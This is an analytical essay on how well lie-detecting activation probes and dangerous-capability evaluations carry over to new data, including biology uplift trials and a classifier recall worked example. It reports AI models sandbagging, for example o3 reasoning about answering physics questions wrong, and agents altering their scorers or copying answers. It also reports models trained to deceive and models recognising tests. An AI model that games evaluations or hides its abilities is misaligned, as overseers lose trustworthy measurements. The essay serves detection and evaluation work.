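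Some researchers conclude that models have no general representation of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly point in nearly unrelated directions, and that a probe transfers only to tasks whose probes point in a similar direction. Ying and colleagues disagree. Their probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on data like their training data, and probes trained on one of five kinds of true and false statements worked well on the other four. The same probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all six kinds together did well on each, so a shared direction exists even if training on one kind does not find it.

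That probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on, so its success does not show that it would detect a new kind. Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from the similarity between two probes' weights, adjusted for how much the activations vary in each direction. This explains past failures but is little use for forecasting, because it requires a probe trained on the new data, and anyone with the labels to train one could measure the old probe's performance directly.

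### What a score below 0.5 means

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. On these denials, the benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored an AUROC of 0.12.

At an AUROC of 0.12, a random honest reply scores higher than a random lie 88% of the time. Under the normal model, a threshold that flags 1% of the honest replies would catch about 0.003% of the lies, while flagging 1% of replies at random would catch about 1% of them.

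Discounting the margin above chance by up to 100% can lower an AUROC only to 0.5, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.12 is a loss of 184% of that margin. An evaluator can calculate this figure afterwards, but a discount describes a weakening signal, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.12 still has a strong signal that ranks the classes in the wrong order. Averages also hide such reversals, since AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.12 average 0.5, the same as two results at chance. A random-effects forecast on the logit scale handles reversals better because its prediction interval can extend below 0.5.

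Reversing every score would turn 0.12 into 0.88. But the operator would need labelled lies of this kind to know to reverse the scores, and reversing them would worsen the probe's results on the kinds of lies it already ranks correctly.

A probe's predictions can reverse when a feature that accompanies lies in the training data accompanies honesty in the new data. To create an extreme case, Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be dishonest and labeled its true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

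More complex probes do not reliably prevent reversal. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained six kinds of probe at two depths of a Mistral model on lies other than denials of knowledge, then tested them on the model's denials. Eleven of the twelve AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19, and the other was 0.42. Probes trained on half of the denials scored 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half. However, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that larger probes helped on unfamiliar kinds of lies from the same benchmark.

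### Controls for chance and wording

Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe for Llama-3.3-70B by the benchmark's method, but at the middle layer. Its AUROC on denials of knowledge was 0.936. Two controls show that this is weaker evidence of a fix for the reversal than the score suggests.

As a first control, Al Zami and colleagues compared the trained probe with chance by scoring the same replies along 1,000 random directions in the activations. The middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs extended up to 0.926, so the trained probe barely beat the best random directions.

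Random directions do this well because nearly all the lies use the same few words. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials such as "I do not know the answer", compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A detector that simply flagged denials would have a recall of 89.9% and a false-positive rate of 6.75%. For a detector that gives only yes or no,

AUROC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

which comes to 0.916. Denials have similar activations, so a random direction that happens to point toward them scores very high, and one that points away scores very low. By symmetry, the random range at this layer should extend down to about 0.07. Some reversals may therefore be accidents of wording, and say little about how the model represents lies.

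The second control holds the wording fixed. Al Zami and colleagues selected 78 lies and 112 honest denials that consist of exactly the same sentence. The trained probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779 on these replies, a loss of 36% of its margin over chance, while the random range reached 0.733. The probe was therefore detecting something besides the wording, but it could have been the subject of the question, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

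They also built a detector without using any lies. They added the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, then used the difference between the average activations for the two sets. On identical sentences, this detector scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for a Mistral model, both above the random range. It only just exceeded that range for a Qwen model and fell within it for a Gemma model, where the test had only 34 lies.

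### Whether the model believes what it says

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the statement or learned to repeat it as a reflex. In either case the model isn't lying, so a probe that gives the statement a low score may be right, even though the score counts as an error because the statement is labeled a lie.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they then trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine grammar in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender when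 asked.

Three detectors that use activations or the probabilities of the model's answers did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie, which suggests that doubtful labels did not cause the earlier failures. The detectors' median balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest replies left unflagged, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Chance is 0.5, so even the best detector lost more than half of its margin over chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs visible in it.

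### Two studies with better results

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 8,000 artificial examples to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, most of them written by people. The mean AUROC was 0.916.

The training data probably helped. GPT-4o wrote the examples in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with instructions to keep the two as similar as possible. The pairs varied in subject, language, length, tone and style, and the researchers removed examples that a word-counting classifier could identify too easily. A classifier based only on word statistics did far worse than the probe on the test datasets, so the probe was using more than vocabulary. It still made some vocabulary-based mistakes, such as treating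 a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes.

Several features of the test also made it easier than real use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the definition of high stakes stayed the same. The researchers discarded ambiguous test examples. They also chose the type of probe using separate examples from four of the six test datasets, so only two datasets were entirely new. On one of those, about mental health, the probe did worse than every language-model classifier in the comparison.

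The best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, so a mean AUROC above 0.91 was not enough for a tool that blocks users directly. Adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved performance, and the synthetic data remained useful even with 256 such examples.

FIBS, short for "Falsehoods in Broad Settings", is a much larger training set for deception probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, with equal numbers of true and false cases and no more than 8,000 transcripts per family. They controlled for length and number of messages, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. In most transcripts, a follow-up question asks whether the previous answer was honest. Both the first answer and the reply can be true or false, so a "yes" or "no" doesn't reveal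 the label.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 153,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents secretly pursuing a second task, a setting absent from the training data. Performance kept improving as the training data grew to 153,000 transcripts, and the best AUROCs in two such settings were 0.987 and 0.980. Every probe did much worse on the smallest language models.

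The experiment shows the value of more data more clearly than the value of more variety, because even the smallest training sets drew equally on all 28 families. Al Zami and colleagues tested variety more directly. Probes trained on one dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on others, a loss of 52%. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth gave 0.850, a loss of 28% from the same starting point. But variety doesn't always help, since a detector they built from role-play answers to 150 varied questions did slightly worse than one built from the best single group of questions.

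FIBS probes also did well on most of the seven models from the UK institute, with AUROCs of at least 0.90 on four and of 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender. The AUROC was 0.63 on a model that deliberately fails mathematics questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of its behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but it also shows how hard it is to distinguish a failed probe from a wrong label.

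These AUROCs are not directly comparable with the earlier balanced accuracies, which depend on a threshold. They also do not establish that probes outperform comparing the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" in reply to the follow-up question. Across these seven models and an eighth, that comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, while the most flexible probe had 0.908.

### Features that predict a small loss

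Varied training sources and matched wording improve the probe. The evidence for variety is good but not conclusive, because the studies that used more sources often also had more data and better controls. The evidence for matched wording is stronger, because Wang and colleagues and Al Zami and colleagues both changed the wording and saw the scores change sharply. A study should include harmless examples in the same form as the harmful ones and report the probe's results on them separately. If it does not, a simple check is to compare the probe with a word-counting classifier on data from a new source.

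Checking labels against the model's beliefs and fixing thresholds in advance make a probe's reported score more reliable, so it drops less on new data, but they don't improve the probe itself. Checking beliefs matters mainly for deception, because a request for a weapon is harmful whatever the model believes.

Changing the threshold can alter a result more than any of the other corrections. Apollo's researchers reported recall of at least 96% at 1% false positives. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold, and recall was 73.2% after they corrected it. The middle-layer probe with an AUROC of 0.936 on denials of knowledge caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. Even when Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold on each dataset's own honest replies, none of their six detectors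 caught at least half of the lies at 1% false positives.

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on data that differed from the test data, so their error rates include the added error from keeping an old threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for their agent tests on the test data itself, so those recall figures are too high to use as a forecast. In a separate test on one model with a hidden goal, they used thresholds set on familiar data, and the probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 3% of the honest ones.

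An operator who knows which kind of deception to expect may do better with a specialised probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that for 12 of 16 types of deception, a probe built for that type beat a general probe on it. Choosing among the probes takes labelled examples, and the choice is unstable. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time.

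Fomin's loss rates remain a reasonable first estimate for a probe trained on varied sources with matched wording, if the new data is of a familiar kind. No percentage loss is a safe estimate for a deception probe trained on a single kind of lie. Its operator should assume that it could rank lies of a new kind as less deceptive than honest statements, until a test on labelled examples of that kind shows otherwise.

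## Discounting dangerous-capability evaluations

Lowering a classifier's test score is cautious, because a classifier with an inflated score will miss more harmful requests than expected. The same adjustment can be risky for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a low score is reassuring. If an evaluator lowers a model's score on a cyberattack test to allow for contamination, but the test had understated what the model can do, the developer may release the model without safeguards it needs. Since the error could go either way, the usual approach is to widen the interval around the score, and to change the score itself only for a flaw that someone has found and measured.

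### Why a score can be wrong in either direction

According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), benchmark scores can be too high because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because benchmarks leave out many of the complications of real work. Scores can also be too low, because agents fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a login puzzle or a limit on requests, and because evaluators cannot afford long runs on hundreds of tasks.

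Benchmarks also measure average performance, while the danger may depend on the best that a determined person can get from the model. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple phone app and publish it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. It succeeded, with one human intervention when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. An automated benchmark would probably have counted this as a failure. But one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

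The size of the overstatement probably depends on how easily software can check the work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the tests run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A high score on coding tasks may therefore overstate a model's ability to plan a novel research project. It is a better guide to hacking ability, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked.

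Scores also depend on the test setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of simulated cyberattacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A score obtained under those conditions is a lower bound on capability, even after discounting for contamination.

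### What reviews of agent logs found

An agent's log records its instructions, steps and final answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which someone read the logs and found that the score was misleading. Some agents found the answers to security challenges in blog posts, copied bug fixes from a project's later history, or altered the code that scored them. Others failed because tools were missing, or because the scorer counted a refusal as a lack of ability.

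The table lists the cases with a measured size, including the token budget and another case from OpenAI's playbook that concerns a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

| Flaw | Error in the score | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Successes through shortcuts in METR's tasks | Too high | GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to 6 without them |
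| Scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks | Too low | 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Overly strict answer key in CORE-Bench | Too low | 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Missing software packages in a cybersecurity test | Too low | Installing them raised performance by 10% |
| Limited token budget in a cyberattack test | Too low | Ten times the budget raised performance by up to 59% |
| Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline | Too low | The average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0% without them |

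More of these errors make scores too low than too high, but that may only reflect where people looked. Kirgis and colleagues themselves reviewed τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can handle an airline's customers. The score is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at a task. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as answer keys that broke the airline's own policy. The average scores with and without the faulty tasks imply that agents scored only 1.6% on those tasks, so removing them was bound to nearly double the average. But the reviewers started from tasks that almost every agent failed and had their language-model assistants examine only failed runs, so they could find errors that made scores too low but not errors that made them too high.

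Reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty. An earlier review by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. Two language models using the same written criteria flagged 35 and 33 tasks.

An evaluator can use a log review to estimate a range for a model's success rate. Suppose a model breaks into 10 of 50 simulated company networks. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 11% to 33%. The evaluator then finds in the logs that 3 of the successes relied on a password file left in the test by mistake, and that 8 of the failures were on networks that a fault made impossible to enter.

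- If the 3 successes don't count and the model would have failed on all 8 repaired networks, its success rate is 7 in 50, or 14%.
- If the 3 successes do count, because real companies also leave passwords lying around, and the model would have entered all 8 repaired networks, its rate is 18 in 50, or 36%.

With sampling error added to each end, the interval runs from 7% to 50%. Counting the 3 doubtful successes as failures and excluding the 8 faulty networks would give a single figure of 7 in 42, or 17%, which is below the original 20%. Repairing and rerunning the 8 networks would narrow the range far more than any calculation.

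### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently than it would in use. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is the most worrying form because it makes a dangerous model look safe. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would bring a penalty. In other runs, the model considered underperforming but answered honestly, so its final answers look the same as those of a model that never considered it.

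Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by telling it, in effect, that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, scoring 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, versus 0% of comparison samples without the incentive. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it believed its honesty was being tested. The result is good evidence against routine sandbagging, but weaker evidence about how a model would behave if it believed the threat was real.

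No one has established how many points to add to a score for a given rate of test recognition. Comparing runs with and without signs of recognition is a start, but some tasks may be both harder and more obviously artificial, which would distort the comparison. It also requires access to the model's reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down. An evaluator who finds frequent recognition should therefore treat the score as weaker evidence of low ability, and set no upper limit on the interval unless other evidence supports one.

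### The Active Site trial

An uplift study measures how much better people perform with a model than without it, whereas most capability evaluations test a model alone. The largest uplift study in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to have access to either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, with no instructions beyond the goal. Three core tasks together represented the main steps in building a virus, using low-risk materials. The scientists who scored the work did not know who had used a model.

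Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the language-model group had completed all three tasks, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The results for individual tasks are more favorable to the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports higher success rates with language models on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference, though this was one of several such comparisons.

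Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who gets ahead at the second step of a task is also more likely to reach the third and fourth, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. A statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further.

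Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. Both predictions were too high, especially the one for the group with models. The trial's data are consistent with a difference anywhere from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the language-model group, which rules out the predicted gain of 15 points. The data do not rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25, because completion was so rare that even doubling the rate would have added only a few people.

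After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks, with partial pooling across tasks and an allowance for differences in skill between participants. For the three core tasks together, it estimated that language models multiplied the success rate by 1.32. The raw ratio was below 1, but the estimate was higher because the Bayesian model drew on the better results for individual tasks. For an untested task of the same general kind, it estimated a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that language models help.

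The estimate for a new task is the kind of forecast an evaluator needs, but it is based on only five tasks, too few to show how much the benefit varies between tasks. The interval therefore depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. It also applies only to similar tasks done by similar people with the same language models.

The trial was large enough to detect a very large effect but not a moderate one. With a baseline completion rate of 6.6%, a study needs roughly 45 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, and roughly 440 per group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling. The trial cannot show whether a doubling matters in terms of risk, but if thousands of people were trying, a rise from 6.6% to 13% could matter a great deal.

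Nobody yet knows whether the trial overstates or understates the effect outside the laboratory, as one of its organisers accepts in a piece for METR. It could overstate the effect because the organisers simplified some of the work and supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. But it could also understate the effect, because 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and real users could have months to learn such methods.

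The study also used models that several newer generations have since replaced. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only around the seventh week of sessions. The upper limit of 2.62 is evidence about mid-2025 models, so an evaluator should not use it as a ceiling for a model released in late 2026.

### Why computer-based tasks showed larger gains

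*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect. The researchers gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert results. Most participants (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting risky information from the models despite the safeguards.

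Both studies can be right because they measured different things. In a computer-based task, the model's answer can be the finished work, and a novice only has to pass it on. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some participants made the answers worse. In a laboratory, the novice still has to do the physical work, even with a perfect answer. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows how to handle equipment. The models also often gave wrong answers when participants asked them to choose materials for one of the core tasks.

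The difference in time may matter too. Active Site's internet group had 156 hours to find what it needed, so a model that saved its users several days of searching might have had little effect on who finished. In cell culture, the language-model group finished about six days earlier than the internet group.

An evaluator therefore cannot apply the ratio of 4.16 to laboratory work. Multiplying the internet group's 55% success rate in cell culture by 4.16 would give an impossible 230%. Even when the result is a possible rate, a ratio from tasks limited by knowledge is weak evidence about tasks limited by manual skill. The computer-based study is the better guide to harms that depend mainly on written plans or analysis, and the trial is better for harms that depend on a novice's work in a laboratory. Neither is a good guide for an experienced biologist, who already has the manual skills and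 so might gain more from better answers than the novices in the trial did.

### The same models on a revised task set

An evaluator can measure how far a score depends on the choice of tasks by testing the same models on different ones. METR did part of this in January 2026. It calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

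Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, leaving 102 unchanged. It also switched to new testing software, but METR attributes little of the change in results to that.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
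|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The typical change (root mean square on the log scale) was a factor of 1.5. For the five newer models it was about 1.3, and all five scores rose. Lowering those models' old scores as a precaution against overfitting would have moved them further from the new results. Many tasks appeared in both versions, so a completely new set of tasks could produce larger changes.

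The large falls for GPT-4 may exaggerate the difference in measured ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a small change in a model's success rate can move its horizon a long way within that range. A tenfold rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also a much smaller improvement in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

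Even a few tasks can change the result for a strong model. When METR (2026) excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that were publicly available, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models the change was only 5% to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a handful of public tasks that involve optimising AI software. Either contamination or real skill at such tasks would produce this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks in question, and the model also does well on other tasks of that kind. Reporting only the lower figure would assume contamination without evidence, so the evaluator should report both.

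The fitted curve can distort the estimate of a model's horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattened its curve and moved the 50% success point to longer tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's record improved but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

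The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in them, as large as the usual difference between people, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. New tasks affected the trend more, with METR's revision shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

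### Zero successes in 40 tasks

Evaluators often report that a model failed every task in a dangerous category. If the model's true success rate on such tasks is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of failing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 tasks, the bound is 7.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation, here 7.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 consecutive failures, which is also the number of harmless cases needed to establish a false-positive rate below 1%.

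The bound applies only to tasks drawn from the same pool and run with the same tools and budget. If the 40 tasks are all exercises on small simulated networks, the result gives no bound on the model's success rate against a real company, even if the model fails many more such exercises.

Even within the pool, 40 tasks may provide less evidence than the number suggests.

| Situation | Effective number of tasks | Upper bound |
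|---|---|---|
| 40 independent, working tasks | 40 | 7.2% |
| Half the tasks are impossible because of faults | 20 | 13.9% |
| Tasks come in 8 groups that succeed or fail together | 8 | 31.2% |

A model that deliberately failed the tasks would also score zero, and then the calculation would give no bound at all on its ability.

A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can retry. If each attempt had an independent 7.2% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 53% of the time. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of one success alongside the success rate, because a cheap attack that usually fails can still be practical. After 40 failures, an evaluator can only put a lower limit on that cost. At $50 per attempt, a 7.2% success rate implies about $700 per success, so the evaluator cannot rule out a cost that low.

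### Predicting human uplift from benchmark scores

Uplift trials are too slow to repeat for every model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and several new models appeared while it was running. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore propose to predict uplift from benchmark scores. They define uplift U as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and suggest a regression on scores BM₁ to BMₙ:

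U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Researchers would fit the coefficients to past trials, then use them to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would need a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift exceeded a set threshold.

The main objection is that few trials exist to fit the regression. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists nine values of U from five studies, most of which asked people to write plans or answer questions. The values range from 0.94 to 2.5, and seven of them come from studies that did not publish their sample sizes. Much of the variation may be noise. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Anthropic studies gave 2.1 and 1.5 on tasks with the same description, and a third gave 1.32 on a different task. A regression on three benchmarks would estimate four coefficients, including the intercept, from these nine values, and would probably fit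 the noise.

Even with more trials, benchmark scores would have little room left to distinguish a new model from an old one, because models already outscore experts on most of the biology benchmarks. The relationship between scores and uplift also depends on the task, as the contrast between laboratory and computer-based work suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether a safe substitute task predicts uplift on similar tasks, and suggest requiring an R² above 0.25 on new data. That is a low bar, because at an R² of 0.25 the typical prediction error is still 87% as large as it would be if the evaluator guessed the average every time.

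Another approach uses expert judgement where data are missing. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts estimate how these numbers would change for a model with a given benchmark score, and a simulation combines their estimates into a range. Others can see each assumption and dispute it separately. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm to check the results against. The expert estimates may also be unreliable, since experts and forecasters who predicted the results of the Active Site trial overestimated completion with language models about fivefold.

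The organiser who wrote for METR proposes running trials about twice a year, each with several models, and using benchmarks to track changes in between. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. At about two trials a year, the regression would have only a handful of comparable trials after two years, so for now benchmark scores are more useful for deciding which models need a trial than for estimating the trial's result. The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, which is not possible for a model whose weights anyone can download.

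## Combining the corrections and keeping the estimate current

An evaluator rarely needs every correction, because a result on unfamiliar data already contains several of the losses that a result on familiar data leaves out. The work goes in this order:

1. State the target: the users, the unit, the threshold, the period and the kind of attacker.
2. Start from the most external result available, meaning the one whose data had the least influence on the tool and most resembles the target.
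3. Add only the losses that this result leaves out.
4. Widen the interval to allow for sources that nobody has tested.
5. Convert the result to recall and false alarms at the target's base rate.
6. Decide whether to use the tool, and at what threshold.

The order of the corrections is the same for a dangerous-capability evaluation, but the unmeasured errors widen the interval in both directions instead of lowering the score.

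| Starting result | Losses it already includes | Losses still to add |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the training data | None | Overfitting, and everything below |
| Cross-validation with random folds | Overfitting to the training examples | Near-duplicates, new sources, time, adaptive attackers |
| Sources left out of training | Overfitting, near-duplicates within a source, shortcuts tied to a source | An outdated threshold, time, adaptive attackers |
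| Labelled sample of the target's own traffic | All of these, up to the day of the sample | Later changes, adaptive attackers |

Any of these results also needs a correction for selection if the developer used it to choose between versions of the tool.

Sperrin and colleagues call the remaining difference between the test data and the target a "validation gap". An evaluator can measure it by training a model to tell the two datasets apart, which requires no harm labels. If the model does this easily, the test result may not carry over. An evaluator who knows the performance for each group can also reweight the groups to match the target. Suppose a guard catches 60% of direct requests and 20% of role-play attacks. Its recall is 40% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 28% for an operator whose attackers use role-play four times out of five.

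### Counting the same loss twice

Multiplying separate discounts is correct only if each one measures the loss that remains after the others are applied. Published losses don't meet this condition, because they are usually measured from a development score to a score on new data and so combine the effects of several causes.

Suppose a guard has an AUROC of 0.98 in cross-validation and 0.91 on left-out sources. Because the deployment is also unfamiliar, a cautious evaluator starts from 0.91 and subtracts 17.2% of the margin above chance, the median loss for medical models on distantly related patients. That gives 0.84. The evaluator then subtracts another 15% because the guard lost that much of its margin with grouped folds, which gives 0.79. Both discounts count the same problems twice, since the 0.91 was already measured on unfamiliar sources whose near-duplicates had been removed from training.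 Under the normal model, recall at 1% false positives is 33% at an AUROC of 0.91 and 12% at 0.79, so the repeated discounts cut the guard's estimated recall on new sources by almost two thirds.

An estimate that is too low can also do harm, because an operator who believes it may discard a useful tool, or loosen the threshold to regain recall and block many more harmless users.

### One classifier from start to finish

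The operator of this guard expects 10 million messages a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. The planned threshold flags 1% of harmless messages, and for now the target excludes attackers who adapt. The estimate uses the AUROC of 0.91 from the test on left-out sources because that is the most external result. The cross-validated 0.98 appears below only to show what the operator would have expected without that test.

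| Result used | AUROC | Recall | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.98 | 72% | 718 | 100,000 | 139 |
| Left-out sources | 0.91 | 33% | 334 | 100,000 | 299 |

The fall in AUROC costs 384 catches a month and saves no false alarms, because the threshold fixes their number.

The next step is to calculate a prediction interval. Suppose the AUROC of 0.91 is an average over eight left-out sources, taken on the logit scale, and the sources' logits have a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% prediction interval for a new source then runs from 0.58 to 0.99 in AUROC, or from 2% to 79% in recall. This is too wide to act on. The middle half of the forecast is more useful, and it gives an even chance that AUROC will fall between 0.85 and 0.95, and recall between 19% and 49%.

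To decide, the operator has to compare catches with false alarms. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found that recent ones recommend a measure called net benefit. Leaving out the usual division by the number of cases, it is

net benefit = harmful cases caught − w × false alarms

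where w is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one catch. If the operator would accept 200 false alarms to stop one harmful message, w is 1/200. The cross-validated result then gives a net benefit of 718 − 500 = 218, and the result on left-out sources gives 334 − 500 = −166. The discount therefore reverses the decision to use the guard at this threshold.

A stricter threshold may still be worthwhile. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the guard would catch about 116 harmful messages and raise 10,000 false alarms, for a net benefit of 66. Across the middle half of the forecast, the net benefit ranges from about zero to 167 at this threshold but stays below zero at the original one. The operator should choose the stricter threshold and look for another way to catch the harmful messages the guard misses.

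All these recalls come from the normal model, which can be badly wrong for particular attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals, on twelve families of jailbreaks and four language models. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts. On Llama-3, its mean AUROC was 0.962. For that AUROC, the normal model predicts a recall of about 50% at MTK's actual false-positive rate of 0.6%, but its mean recall was 17%. On one family of attacks that share a template, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks, even with a false-positive budget of 5%.

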